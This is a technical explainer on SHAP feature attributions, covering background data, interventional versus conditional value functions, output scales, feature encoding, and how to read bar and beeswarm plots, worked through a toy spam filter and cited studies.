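Random sampling of the background matters most for rare features. SHAP's tool for filling in tabular features uses at most 100 background rows unless the user raises the limit. Since 1% of messages carry a program, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the SHAP value of *executable* for a message without a program is exactly 0 instead of −0.03, and if the sample contains two messages with programs, the value is −0.06. A different background set changes the quantity that the method estimates (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026),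 so more computing time on the same 100 rows cannot correct the error. Since version 0.52 (May 2026), the package has logged a notice when it cuts the background down (SHAP's *Release notes*, 2026).

### Two ways to fill in unknown features

Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features from random background rows, whether or not they go with the known ones. Conditional SHAP uses the same Shapley formula with a different value function:

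$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

This averages the model's output over only those cases that share the known values.

We can illustrate the difference by adding a fifth feature to the spam filter, *new domain*, which is 1 if the sender's domain is less than a month old. The filter receives this feature but ignores it. *New domain* is 1 for half of all messages, and 80% of those come from unknown senders, compared with 20% of the rest. Nothing else depends on *new domain*.

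For a message from an unknown sender with a new domain, interventional SHAP gives +1 to *unknown* and 0 to *new domain*, as before. Under conditional SHAP, if *new domain* comes first, it raises the expected sender term from 1 to 1.6, and *unknown* then raises it to 2. If *unknown* comes first, it raises the term from 1 to 2 and *new domain* adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives +0.7 for *unknown* and +0.3 for *new domain*, although the filter never uses the domain.

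Interventional SHAP is the better choice for learning how the model responds to its inputs, since it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. SHAP's documentation, citing a 2020 paper by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, says this option handles dependent features by the rules of causal inference. However, changing *unknown* from 1 to 0 in the calculation changes only the model's input, not whether the person is a stranger. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world without further assumptions.

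However, the model then has to score combinations that may never occur, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and its outputs there depend on how it extrapolates. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can exploit this by building a biased model that gives unbiased outputs on such combinations, so that its SHAP values look harmless.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations and credits a feature for the information it carries about the others. That may suit a researcher who uses the filter to study spam rather than to check the filter itself. But with many features, few background cases match the known values exactly, so the researcher must estimate the conditional averages, often with a second model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason the interventional rule is more common in practice.

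*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gave the choice its usual name. Using two applications with real data, it argues that neither rule is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. By default, SHAP's tree explainer uses the interventional rule if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent method if not, so a user can change the kind of SHAP value without noticing by leaving out one argument.

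### Dependent features in malware detectors

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines these problems in classifiers that inspect Windows program files without running them. The features include byte frequencies, text strings, file headers and lists of imported functions. They all come from the same file, and compressing or encrypting a program changes many of them at once.

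They prove four lemmas. The first is that whenever groups of features depend on one another, interventional SHAP scores artificial files whose distribution differs from that of real ones. The other three concern conditional SHAP. If a model uses one feature and the data contain *m* − 1 others that carry exactly the same information, each of the *m* gets 1/*m* of the credit. A feature need not be an exact copy to receive credit, as the lemma on proxies shows. Suppose the model's output is *g*(*B*), which depends only on feature *B*, while *R* is another feature that the model never uses. Then the SHAP value of *R* is

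$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[g(B) \mid R = r] - E[g(B)]\right)$$

In half of the orders, *R* comes first and contributes the whole change in the expected output. In the other half, *B* has already fixed the output, so *R* contributes 0. For *new domain*, the formula gives ½(1.6 − 1) = 0.3.

It follows from this formula that if the relation between *R* and *B* reverses, so does the sign of *R*'s SHAP value. Suppose that in another company's mail only 20% of messages from new domains come from unknown senders. The expected value of the sender term given a new domain is then 0.4, so for the same filter and the same message, *new domain* gets −0.3 and *unknown* gets +1.3. A reader who believed that the plot described the filter's rules would wrongly conclude that the filter lowers its score for new domains.

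Mohseni and colleagues trained LightGBM and XGBoost detectors on each of three malware collections, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. All six detectors were accurate, with AUCs between 0.953 and 0.996 (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one). In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte, entropy and string features were clearly correlated. For EMBER-2024, they instead measured how much two groups of features together reveal about the classification beyond what each reveals alone, and found up to about 0.20 bits. This is weaker evidence of dependence because independent features can also be more informative together, just as two independent fair coin flips determine whether the coins match even though neither flip alone helps predict it.

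They also added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. When they copied 20 features once each, the originals' total attribution in the LightGBM detector fell from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the halving that the lemma on copies predicts, and the copies received 2.26. As the number of copies rose to 100, the average loss was about 45% for LightGBM and 38% for XGBoost. In XGBoost, some groups lost more than 80% and others gained.

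These figures are weaker evidence about SHAP than Mohseni and colleagues suggest. They describe the detector as fixed, but they explain the results by how the tree-building programs choose between a feature and its copy, which happens only during training. A tree model trained without the copies would not split on them, and TreeSHAP would give them 0. So at least part of the shift in credit probably reflects new detectors that used the copies. The experiments also did not demonstrate the sign reversal on real files, so that result rests on the proof, which is sound.

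### Log-odds, probability or label

SHAP values can explain a two-class classifier's log-odds, its predicted probability, or its label, which is 1 when the probability is above the threshold and 0 when it is below. These outputs are related nonlinearly, so no simple formula converts SHAP values for one into values for another.

The same change in log-odds moves the probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 6 to 7 moves the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9991. A feature that adds 1 to a log-odds of 6 can still get more credit on the probability scale than this small change suggests, because SHAP averages its contribution over the orders in which the features become known. Suppose a classifier has log-odds 6*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are independent and each is 1 half of the time.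 In a case where both are 1, *b* adds 0.0008 to the expected probability if it comes second, but 0.058 if it comes first. Its SHAP value is the average, about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for *a*.

The three scales give the following values for the long message from a stranger, using a threshold of 0.9 for the label. Computing the probability column requires numerical integration over message length.

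| | Log-odds | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −2.0 | 0.183 | 0.0018 |
| length | +2 | +0.372 | +0.0022 |
| *unknown* | +1 | +0.171 | +0.0014 |
| *link* | −0.1 | −0.017 | −0.0001 |
| *executable* | −0.03 | −0.004 | −0.0053 |
| Output | 0.87 | 0.705 | 0 |

The features rank in the same order for log-odds and probability. For the label, *executable* moves from last place to first, because at this threshold no message without a program can be labeled spam. All the label values are close to 0 because only 0.18% of messages are labeled spam and this one isn't.

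The sign of a SHAP value can also differ between output scales. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, worked out where a feature's SHAP value is 0 on each scale for a classifier that adds up two independent, normally distributed features. On the log-odds scale, the value is 0 exactly when the feature is at its mean. On the other two scales, the point where it is 0 also depends on the value of the other feature and on how much both features vary.

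Suppose the average log-odds is 1 and the two features' contributions have standard deviations of 2 and 1. When both features are at their means, their log-odds SHAP values are 0, but Kumar and Chandran's formulas give SHAP values of about +0.07 and +0.02 for the probability, and +0.24 and +0.09 for the label at a threshold of 0.5. This happens because learning a feature's value removes uncertainty. When the average log-odds is above 0, the spread of cases lowers the average probability because the probability curve flattens at the top, so removing some of the spread raises it. Knowing that a feature is average can therefore raise the probability. When the average log-odds is below 0, as in the spam filter, the effect is reversed.

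Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases with these settings. The log-odds and probability scales disagreed about sign in 11% of cases and about the most important feature in 6%. The log-odds and label scales disagreed about sign in 24% of cases and about the most important feature in 11%. When the features varied very little, log-odds and probability agreed almost perfectly, because the curve relating them is nearly straight over a short range.

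They recommend explaining whatever output people use, such as the probability when a bank estimates its losses and the decision when it accepts or rejects loans. That is sensible for probabilities, but for decisions, as they note, the values jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations.

### What common tools explain by default

By default, SHAP's tree explainer explains the model's raw output, whether that is log-odds or a probability. Users can ask for probabilities instead, but only with the interventional rule. Kernel SHAP keeps the unit of whatever function the user passes to it, and according to SHAP's documentation, a "logit" setting converts probabilities into log-odds. According to the documentation of the R plotting package shapviz, Kernel SHAP explains a random forest on the probability scale, and users who want log-odds have to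 supply their own prediction function.

According to the documentation of RAPIDS, a set of software libraries for graphics processors, the logit setting averages the model's output in probability units but explains it in log-odds. For the spam filter, the base value would then be the log-odds of the average probability (0.183), which is about −1.5. TreeSHAP on log-odds would give −2.0. Both plots would have "log-odds" on the axis, but their zero lines would represent different outputs.

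A classifier with more than two classes has one output per class, so each feature gets a separate SHAP value for each class, and each class has its own base value. If the outputs are probabilities, a feature's SHAP values for one case add up to 0 across the classes because the probabilities add up to 1, so a feature that makes "spam" more likely must make some other class less likely. This does not hold for raw scores. If a feature adds 1 to the score of every class, the probabilities don't change, but the feature can have a SHAP value far from 0 for every class.

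Scikit-learn's random forests return a probability for each class even when there are only two. The SHAP values for "not spam" are then those for "spam" with the signs reversed. Plotting the wrong class therefore reverses the sign of every value but leaves its size correct. Version 0.45 of the SHAP package (March 2024) made this kind of mistake easier. Earlier versions returned a list with one table per class, and `shap_values[1]` selected the second class. The package now returns a single array, and the same code selects the second case. SHAP's summary bar plot stacks the classes into one bar per feature.

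### Feature encoding

Re-encoding a feature does not change any SHAP values if each original value gets its own new value and the model makes the matching conversion. For example, length could be given in characters instead of on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping values can change SHAP values, because the model can no longer distinguish between cases within a group.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how grouping ages changes SHAP values. He trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without retraining the model, he then replaced each person's age in its input with the midpoint of an age group, using three, five or ten groups of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. He computed KernelSHAP values on the probability scale for the same 120 people each time. To account for run-to-run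 variation, he repeated the calculation on the original ages with different random seeds, and counted a change as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between those repeats.

| Age groups | Predicted class changed | Median change in age's SHAP value | Large change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 0.0215 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 0.0033 | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 0.0012 | 52% |
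| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 0.0062 | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 0.0036 | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 0.0009 | 45% |

When people whose predicted class changed are also counted, between 46% and 100% had a large change in the SHAP value for age. The AUC fell only from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. Checking that a classifier still performs well after a change in data preparation therefore gives little assurance that its explanations are the same.

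"Large" here means large relative to a very small amount of noise. With ten groups containing equal numbers of people, the median change was less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small to see on most plots. With three groups of equal width, the change was about two percentage points, which could matter to someone comparing age with occupation. Each person's feature ranking barely changed in any condition, and the typical top three features stayed the same.

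Rounding the ages also changed the classifier's inputs, and part of the change in the SHAP values followed changes in its probabilities. KernelSHAP builds its artificial cases by combining features of the explained person with features of background people, and rounding the age after combining them gives the same result as rounding everyone's age first. Patel shows that the calculation is therefore exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against a background with rounded ages. With three groups of equal width, the classifier received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41.

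Categorical features are also a problem because many models need a feature such as occupation split into one column of zeros and ones for each possible value, and each column then gets its own SHAP value. Splitting would have turned Patel's 12 features into 106 columns, 15 of them for occupation, so he made KernelSHAP treat each original feature as one unit. Applying interventional SHAP column by column also creates artificial rows in which a person has two occupations or none.

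The same thing can happen to the spam filter. If we replace 2 · *unknown* with *unknown* − *known*, where *known* is 1 for a sender in the address book, and raise the constant by 1, every output stays the same. But an unknown sender now gets +0.5 from each column instead of +1 from one. Seldon's explanation software can add up the values of such columns, which restores the +1 here. In a model with interactions, the sum may differ from the value the category would get as a single feature.

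### What a caption has to state

*Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025), a Python tutorial, shows a typical beeswarm plot for an XGBoost model that predicts whether a bank's customers will open a fixed-term savings account. The caption names the model and the data set. Readers can work out from the code that the values are in log-odds, the method is path-dependent TreeSHAP with the training counts as background, and the dots are customers from the test set. Without the code, a reader cannot tell whether a SHAP value of 0.5 in the figure means 0.5 log-odds or 50 percentage points.

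Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, on the principle that a ranking of features means little without the assumptions behind it. For a SHAP plot, a caption of a few lines can hold the essentials. It should name the output and its unit, and the class if there are several. It should also give the background data and their size, the rule for unknown features, the cases plotted and any grouping or splitting of features. Values from a sampling method need the number of samples as well. A caption for the spam filter could read:

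> The plot shows SHAP values for the log-odds of spam, with a base value of −2.0. The values are interventional, with all mail as the background data, and are computed exactly from the additive formula. Each dot is one of 5,000 test messages. There are four features, and length is rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

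## The bar plot of mean absolute SHAP values

The SHAP values of 5,000 test messages form a table with 5,000 rows, one per message, and four columns, one per feature. The bar plot reduces each column to a single number, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature *j* in case *i*, and *m* is the number of cases, this is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|$$

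The software takes the absolute value of each SHAP value, averages them for each feature, and draws the averages as bars, with the longest at the top. According to SHAP's *bar plot* page, the average covers whatever cases the user passes in.

### Why the signs have to go

In the spam filter, *unknown* has a SHAP value of +1 for half of all messages and −1 for the other half. The signed average is 0, as it would be if the filter did not use the sender.

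In interventional SHAP, each feature's signed SHAP values average to 0 if the averaged cases are also the background data. The method compares each case with each background case, and swapping the two reverses the sign of every feature's contribution. Each comparison occurs in both directions, so the contributions cancel. The average is also 0 in conditional SHAP, because the expected output for any coalition of features, averaged over all cases, equals the base value.

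Path-dependent TreeSHAP can deviate from this. For the correlated coins and the tree that splits on coin 1 first, the signed averages over the training cases are +0.3 for coin 1 and −0.3 for coin 2, so they cancel only when added together.

The signed average of a feature's SHAP values carries information when the explained cases differ from the background. For example, when messages from strangers are explained against a background of all mail, the SHAP values for *unknown* average +1.

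### The spam filter's ranking

Every message gets a SHAP value of either +1 or −1 for *unknown*, so its mean absolute value over all mail, and therefore its bar, is 1.00. The SHAP value of *link* is also the same size for every message, so its bar is 0.10. For *executable*, 1% of messages have an absolute SHAP value of 2.97 and the rest 0.03, so the bar is 0.01 × 2.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.06. The SHAP value of length is 3*z*² − 1, which is negative for medium lengths and positive near both ends of the range. Its mean absolute value is 4/(3√3), or 0.77.

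| Feature | Mean absolute value | Share of total | Root mean square | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *unknown* | 1.00 | 52% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| length | 0.77 | 40% | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| *link* | 0.10 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *executable* | 0.06 | 3% | 0.30 | 2.97 |

The feature with the shortest bar, *executable*, has the largest single contribution. If we sort features by their largest absolute SHAP value instead of the mean, it moves from last place to first, followed by length, *unknown* and *link*.

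The bar plot and the beeswarm plot both sort features by mean absolute SHAP value by default. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, this favours broad average impact over rare but large effects, and users who care about those effects can sort by the maximum instead. The maximum depends on a single case, however. In a sample of messages without any programs, the largest value for *executable* is 0.03, and the feature drops back to last place.

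Squaring the values before averaging gives large contributions more weight without relying on a single case. For the spam filter, it ranks *executable* above *link*. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, describe the mean absolute and mean squared values as the two most common summaries. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score chatbot answers, also ranks the features within each case and takes the harmonic mean of those ranks. For the spam filter, the harmonic mean gives the same order as the mean absolute value.

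### Units, comparisons and shares

A bar has the same unit as the SHAP values it averages, so the bar of 1.00 means that knowing the sender moves the log-odds by 1.00 on average, up or down. If the classifier outputs probabilities, a bar of 0.05 means an average change of five percentage points. SHAP's default axis label, "mean(|SHAP value|)", doesn't include the unit.

Bar lengths therefore can't be compared between an XGBoost model explained in log-odds and a scikit-learn random forest explained in probabilities. Even when two models share a unit, longer bars may only mean that one model gives more extreme probabilities. For example, if we double every number in the spam filter, including the constant, every log-odds doubles but keeps its sign. At a threshold of 0.5, every message keeps its label, but every bar becomes twice as long.

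Dividing each bar by the sum of all the bars removes the unit. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports importance on five data sets as such percentages, and *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) normalises SHAP values to compare them with mean decrease in impurity, an importance measure computed while training a random forest. The division doesn't change the ranking within a model, and it gives the original and doubled spam filters identical shares.

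The 52% for *unknown* is a share of the total size of the contributions. It doesn't mean that the sender accounts for 52% of the filter's accuracy or decides 52% of the labels. A feature's share also depends on the other features. If we delete the sender term from the filter, length's share rises from 40% to 83%, although its bar stays at 0.77.

### Features below the cut

SHAP's bar plot draws at most ten bars by default. The related Python package shapiq, which adapted SHAP's plotting code, draws ten features and an eleventh bar labeled "Sum of N other features". SHAP's older summary function shows 20 features by default and omits the rest.

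The pooled bar is the sum of the individual features' bars, so it can be long even when each of those bars is short. A hundred features with bars of 0.01 would together match the bar for *unknown*. The pooled bar also overstates the features' joint effect, because their contributions partly cancel within each case. Pooling *link* and *executable* gives 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. If we instead add their signed SHAP values in each message and then average the absolute sums, we get 0.13.

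The same arithmetic matters when a feature occupies several columns. If the sender term is rewritten as *unknown* − *known*, the sender has two bars of 0.50 each, and length moves to first place. Adding up the SHAP values of a feature's columns for each case, before taking absolute values, avoids this. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of drug-delivery particles, merged its columns for missing values with the original features so that each feature had one score.

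SHAP can also group redundant features on the plot. It trains XGBoost models to predict the outcome from pairs of features, then brackets together features that carry much the same information. In SHAP's census example, only relationship and marital status were more than 50% redundant. Because the plot keeps grouped features next to each other, the bars may not run strictly from longest to shortest.

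### Stacked bars for several classes

With more than two classes, each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value for each class. SHAP's summary bar plot stacks these values in one bar per feature, with one colour per class, and sorts the features by total bar length. MathWorks' *plot* function for MATLAB also computes the per-class values.

A segment's length gives the average size of the feature's effect on that class's output. Its colour identifies the class, not the direction of the effect. Only the first segment in each bar starts from a common line, so the others are hard to compare between features by eye. A table of the numbers is better for that comparison.

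If the outputs are probabilities, a feature's SHAP values for one case add up to 0 across the classes, so no class can take up more than half of the feature's stacked bar. With two classes, each takes up exactly half, so the whole bar is twice the mean absolute value for either class. Reading the whole bar as the effect on the probability of spam overstates that effect by a factor of two.

### What the average hides

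A bar doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the spam score. *Unknown* raises the score whenever it is 1, while length raises it at both extremes and lowers it in between, and the plot doesn't distinguish the two patterns. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) proved in *φ-Table* that a feature with a squared term, like length, can have the longest bar in the plot even though the best linear fit to the model's output gives it a slope of exactly 0. They propose printing the slope from a linear fit next to each bar, together with a measure of how well the fit reproduces the model. For the spam filter, length would have a slope of 0, which a reader who didn't look at the bar could mistake for no effect.

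The bar plot also combines how large a feature's effects are with how common they are. *Link* moves every message by 0.1, and *executable* moves almost all of them by 0.03 and a few by 2.97, yet their bars are 0.10 and 0.06. Lundberg and colleagues make this point about their model of mortality risk, where some medical tests had short bars but very large effects for a few people. A short bar alone therefore doesn't show whether a feature can be dropped. The beeswarm plot shows both the size of the effects and how common they are by drawing every case as a dot.

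Separate bars for subgroups recover some of the information lost by averaging. SHAP can draw one set of bars for women and one for men, or use a decision tree to find the groups whose SHAP values differ most. In the census data, those groups were people with low and high capital gains. In the spam filter, the bar for *executable* would be 2.97 among messages with a program and 0.03 among the others.

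The bar plot doesn't show interactions either. For the two coins, the SHAP values of coin 1 in the four rows were 1, −1, 0 and 0, so its bar is 0.5, and so is coin 2's. In that classifier, turning coin 1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the log-odds if coin 2 shows 1 and subtracts 3 if coin 2 shows 0. A classifier whose log-odds is coin 1 + coin 2 has no interaction, because turning coin 1 from 0 to 1 always adds 1. Its bar plot is identical, since each coin's SHAP value is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its base value is also the same, 1.

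### Which cases to average

The choice of cases to average over is separate from the choice of background data. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, advise using cases that the model did not see in training. This is a sensible default because a model can fit quirks of its training cases, but SHAP values on new cases can still reflect those quirks.

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic and included the passenger's ID number, which has no bearing on survival. The ID still got a sizeable SHAP bar. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the cases, so Loecher could average only over cases that a tree had not trained on, and the ID's bar remained. In a simulation with 5 relevant features and 45 irrelevant ones, the bars ranked a random relevant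 feature above a random irrelevant one 56% of the time when computed from the trees' training cases, and 73% when computed from cases they had not trained on.

Loecher treats the ID's bar as a violation of missingness, one of the conditions that SHAP values should satisfy. That seems mistaken, because the trees split on the ID and unseen passengers go through those splits too. The bar accurately reflects the forest's use of the ID. Multiplying each SHAP value by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging removed the ID's contribution in unseen cases, but this measures something different, because it uses the actual outcomes as well as the model's output.

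### Sample size and close ranks

The number of cases needed for a stable order of features depends on how close the bars are in length. Neuhof and Benjamini trained an XGBoost model on bike-rental data and drew 1,000 random samples of 50 cases each. The features appeared in one order in 69.4% of the samples and in another in 29.1%, with the month and the working-day indicator changing ranks between the two.

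Kim and colleagues found that rankings from 50 cases were already stable on small regression data sets. On bike-rental data, the ranking from 50 cases had a correlation of 0.99 with one from up to 600. The two findings are compatible because a high correlation does not guarantee the order of any particular pair of features. Swapping two neighbours in a list of ten lowers the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.99.

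Neuhof and Benjamini address this by giving each feature a range of ranks. For every pair of features, they take the difference between the two absolute SHAP values in each case and test whether the average difference is distinguishable from 0, correcting for the number of tests. A feature's range contains the ranks that are consistent with the statistically significant differences. The ranges were cautious in simulations, covering the true ranks almost 100% of the time against a target of 90%, but the guarantee can fail when a feature has rare, very large values.

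*Executable* is such a feature. In samples of 100 messages, 37% contain no program, and the feature's bar is then 0.03, half the correct length. Every message in such a sample has the same value for the feature, so the error can't be detected from the sample. In about 8% of samples, three or more messages contain a program, and *executable* ranks above *link*. With 1,000 messages, *executable* ranks above *link* in about one in 10,000 samples.

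Using more cases does not reduce differences between models, however. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 XGBoost models of breast cancer data, the order of two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 flipped between models 48% of the time, close to chance. Rankings with clearer gaps between features can survive retraining. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), the top feature ranked first in 96 of 100 models of credit-card default and second in the other four.

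Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the mean absolute SHAP value for the true relation between features and outcome, which no single fitted model matches exactly. Using a fitted model in place of the true relation biases the result, so they add correction terms. The absolute value also has a sharp corner at 0, where the usual theory for confidence intervals does not hold. They round off the corner, tuning the amount so that the intervals remain valid for the original quantity. The mean squared value has no corner, so it needs no rounding.

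## The beeswarm summary plot: dots, colours and direction of effect

The beeswarm plot draws every SHAP value, while the bar plot shows one average per feature. Each feature has a row and each case has one dot in every row, so the spam filter's 5,000 test messages and four features give 20,000 dots. The rows are in the same order as the bars.

### Placing the dots

Each dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value of that row's feature for one case. Dots to the right of the vertical line at zero are cases where the feature raised the output relative to the base value, and dots to the left are cases where it lowered the output. All rows share this axis, so a reader can compare distances from zero across features. The average distance of a row's dots from zero is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value, which is the length of its bar in the bar plot.

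The vertical position only keeps the dots apart. Stata's manual describes each row as a scatterplot with a single dimension, in which the software separates overlapping points to keep them visible. The code of shapiq, adapted from the SHAP package, does this in three steps:

1. It divides the row's range, from the smallest SHAP value to the largest, into 100 equal steps and assigns each dot to the nearest one.
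2. It stacks the dots that share a step. One dot goes on the row's middle line, the next just above it, the next just below, and so on, in random order.
3. It stretches or shrinks all the stacks in the row by the same factor, so that the row fills its allotted height.

In the row for length, the SHAP values run from −1 to 2, so each step is 0.03 wide. About 350 of the 5,000 messages fall in the leftmost step, and only about 25 fall in a step near the other end. The row is therefore thick at −1 and thins out towards 2.

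Because of the third step, the height of a stack doesn't show how many cases are in it. The row for *unknown* has two stacks of about 2,500 dots each, and the row for *executable* has one of about 4,950, yet all three fill the full height. The other 50 messages in the *executable* row, which have a program attached, form a stack a hundredth as tall. That is less than the width of a dot, so the 50 messages look like a single dot at +2.97. SHAP draws opaque dots by default, so the overlap doesn't make that dot darker.

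Crowding can also hide cases entirely. At the default size, a row fits roughly half a dozen dots one above another, so in a stack of thousands most dots lie underneath others. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial that uses a heart-disease model as its example, advises against the plot when a clinically important group has very few patients, since the majority's dots can obscure theirs. The messages with programs remain visible only because their dots lie so far from the rest. If a program added 0.05 to the log-odds instead of 3, the 50 red dots would touch the edge of the blue stack and be easy to miss.

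### What the colours stand for

Colour shows the feature's own value for that case, from blue for low through purple to red for high. Each row has its own scale, so red in the *unknown* row means that the sender is a stranger, and red in the length row means a long message. The colour bar beside the plot is labelled only "Low" and "High" because no single set of numbers would fit every row.

Programs differ in where they put the ends of the colour scale. The SHAP package's plotting code puts the blue end at the feature's 5th percentile and the red end at its 95th, and gives all cases beyond those limits the end colours. shapiq uses the minimum and maximum instead, as does the R package shapviz, according to its documentation for *sv_importance*.

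The difference matters when a feature has outliers. Suppose nearly all messages have between 100 and 5,000 characters but one has 500,000. On a scale from minimum to maximum, a message of 5,000 characters is only 1% of the way from blue to red. Every dot but one looks blue, so the row doesn't seem to show a direction of effect. With the SHAP package's trimmed scale, the outlier is the same red as the other long messages, and the rest spread over the whole range of colours.

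Trimming the colour scale can hide differences between high values. Suppose a feature counts attachments, and 90% of messages have none, 8% have one and the rest have between two and forty. The 95th percentile is one attachment, so messages with one and with forty get the same colour.

For *executable*, the 5th and 95th percentiles are both 0, which leaves no range to colour. The SHAP package then uses the 1st and 99th percentiles, or the minimum and maximum if those are also equal. Messages with a program are red either way. If every plotted case has the same value, shapiq colours the whole row purple. In a sample of 100 messages without any programs, the *executable* row would be a purple clump, but the purple would not indicate a medium value.

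A feature with two values normally shows only pure blue and pure red, and which value is red depends on how someone coded the data. SHAP's *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot*, which explains a model trained on diabetes data, does not specify whether blue stands for men or women. If the coding were reversed and the model adjusted to match, the colours would swap but the dots would not move.

### Missing values and categories

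Grey dots are cases where the feature's value is missing. They still have SHAP values because programs such as XGBoost learn, at each split of a tree, which branch to send missing cases down. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) examined the effect of missing values in California housing data with 20% to 80% of the values missing. When XGBoost handled the missing values directly, they always affected the output strongly and tended to pull the SHAP values far to one side or the other.

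A clump of grey dots far from zero therefore means that the missing value itself shifts the model's prediction. In medical records this may be a real signal, since doctors order some tests only when they suspect an illness. It may also reflect only how a hospital kept its files.

The colour scale runs from low to high, so it doesn't suit unordered categories such as occupation. The SHAP package draws a text column in the same grey it uses for missing values, so an all-grey row does not necessarily mean that data are missing. shapiq converts every column to numbers and stops with an error if it can't. shapviz replaces the categories with numeric codes and colours those, so the row looks normal, but if the codes are alphabetical, red only means that the occupation's name comes late in the alphabet.

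Splitting occupation into columns of zeros and ones avoids this, since red then means that the person has that occupation. But with 15 columns, as in Patel's census data, each person's occupation is spread over 15 dots, one red and 14 blue, and the plot does not connect them. shapviz can merge the SHAP values of such columns into one row, but then it is again unclear how to colour that row.

### Reading direction in the spam filter

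The direction of an effect comes from colour and side together. In the spam filter, the four rows look like this:

| Row | Left of zero | Right of zero |
|---|---|---|
| *unknown* | blue stack at −1 | red stack at +1 |
| length | purple, densest near −1 | red and blue mixed, thinning out towards +2 |
| *link* | blue stack at −0.1 | red stack at +0.1 |
| *executable* | blue stack at −0.03 | what looks like one red dot at +2.97 |

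In three of these rows, red is on the right and blue on the left, so a higher feature value means a higher spam score. The distance between the colours is 2 for *unknown*, 0.2 for *link* and 3 for *executable*. These distances equal the weights in the filter's formula because the filter adds up separate terms. A blue dot on the left means that the message gets less than the average from that feature, not that the filter subtracts anything.

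In the length row, the clearly red dots (long messages) and the clearly blue dots (short messages) are all on the right, while the purple dots (medium-length messages) are on the left. So the spam score doesn't consistently rise or fall with length. A reader who looks only at the red dots could wrongly conclude that longer messages always score higher. Checking where both ends and the middle of the colour scale lie is enough to avoid this mistake.

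### One colour on both sides

Interactions make a row harder to read. Suppose we replace the filter's link term with one that depends on the sender. A link now adds 1 to the log-odds if it comes from a stranger and subtracts 1 if it comes from somebody in the address book. The SHAP values of *link* become:

| | With a link (red) | Without a link (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender | +0.25 | −0.25 |
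| Known sender | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The row now has two stacks, at −0.25 and +0.25, and each is half red and half blue. Adding a link always changes the log-odds by 1, but the row shows no overall direction because the sign of the change depends on the sender, which has its own row. The row also understates the size of the effect. Adding a link to a stranger's message raises the SHAP value for *link* by only 0.5, because the Shapley formula assigns the other half of the joint effect to the sender.

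In SHAP's diabetes example, high values of the feature s5 clearly raise the prediction and low values lower it. For s6, the colours are split about evenly between the two sides of zero. The explanation given with the example is that s6 interacts with other features, which is likely for a model made of trees. But a feature whose effect rises and falls several times over its range would also put similar colours on both sides.

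A tidy row can also hide an interaction. In the two-coin classifier, the row for coin 1 has blue dots at +1 and 0 and red dots at −1 and 0, so heads seems to lower the output. It does on average, but not when coin 2 shows heads. The beeswarm plot is still more informative than the bar plot, because a classifier that adds the two coins has identical bars but shows the opposite direction in its row for coin 1, with blue dots at −0.5 and red dots at +0.5.

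### Income and mortality

SHAP's documentation of the plot uses an XGBoost model, trained on census data for 32,561 people, that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000 in the 1990s. Age is the top row, and its blue dots, the young people, are on the left, so their age lowers the model's score. The colours don't show how young these people are, because the scale has no ages on it. SHAP's *scatter plot* of the same model's SHAP values against age shows that most of the rise in SHAP values comes between 20 and 40.

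Lundberg and colleagues used the beeswarm plot on a model of the risk of death. The data came from a US health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974 and recorded which of them had died by 1992. The dataset had 79 features for 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had died. The model used boosted decision trees fitted to survival times, so its SHAP values measure changes in the log of relative risk, whereas the spam filter's SHAP values measure changes in log-odds.

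In the row for sex, men are blue and lie on the right, so the model gives them a higher risk than women. Many medical tests have a long tail of dots to the right because the test result contributed little for most people but raised the predicted risk a great deal for a few. A test with a low rank in the bar chart could therefore be the most important feature for a particular person, as *executable* is for the few messages that carry a program.

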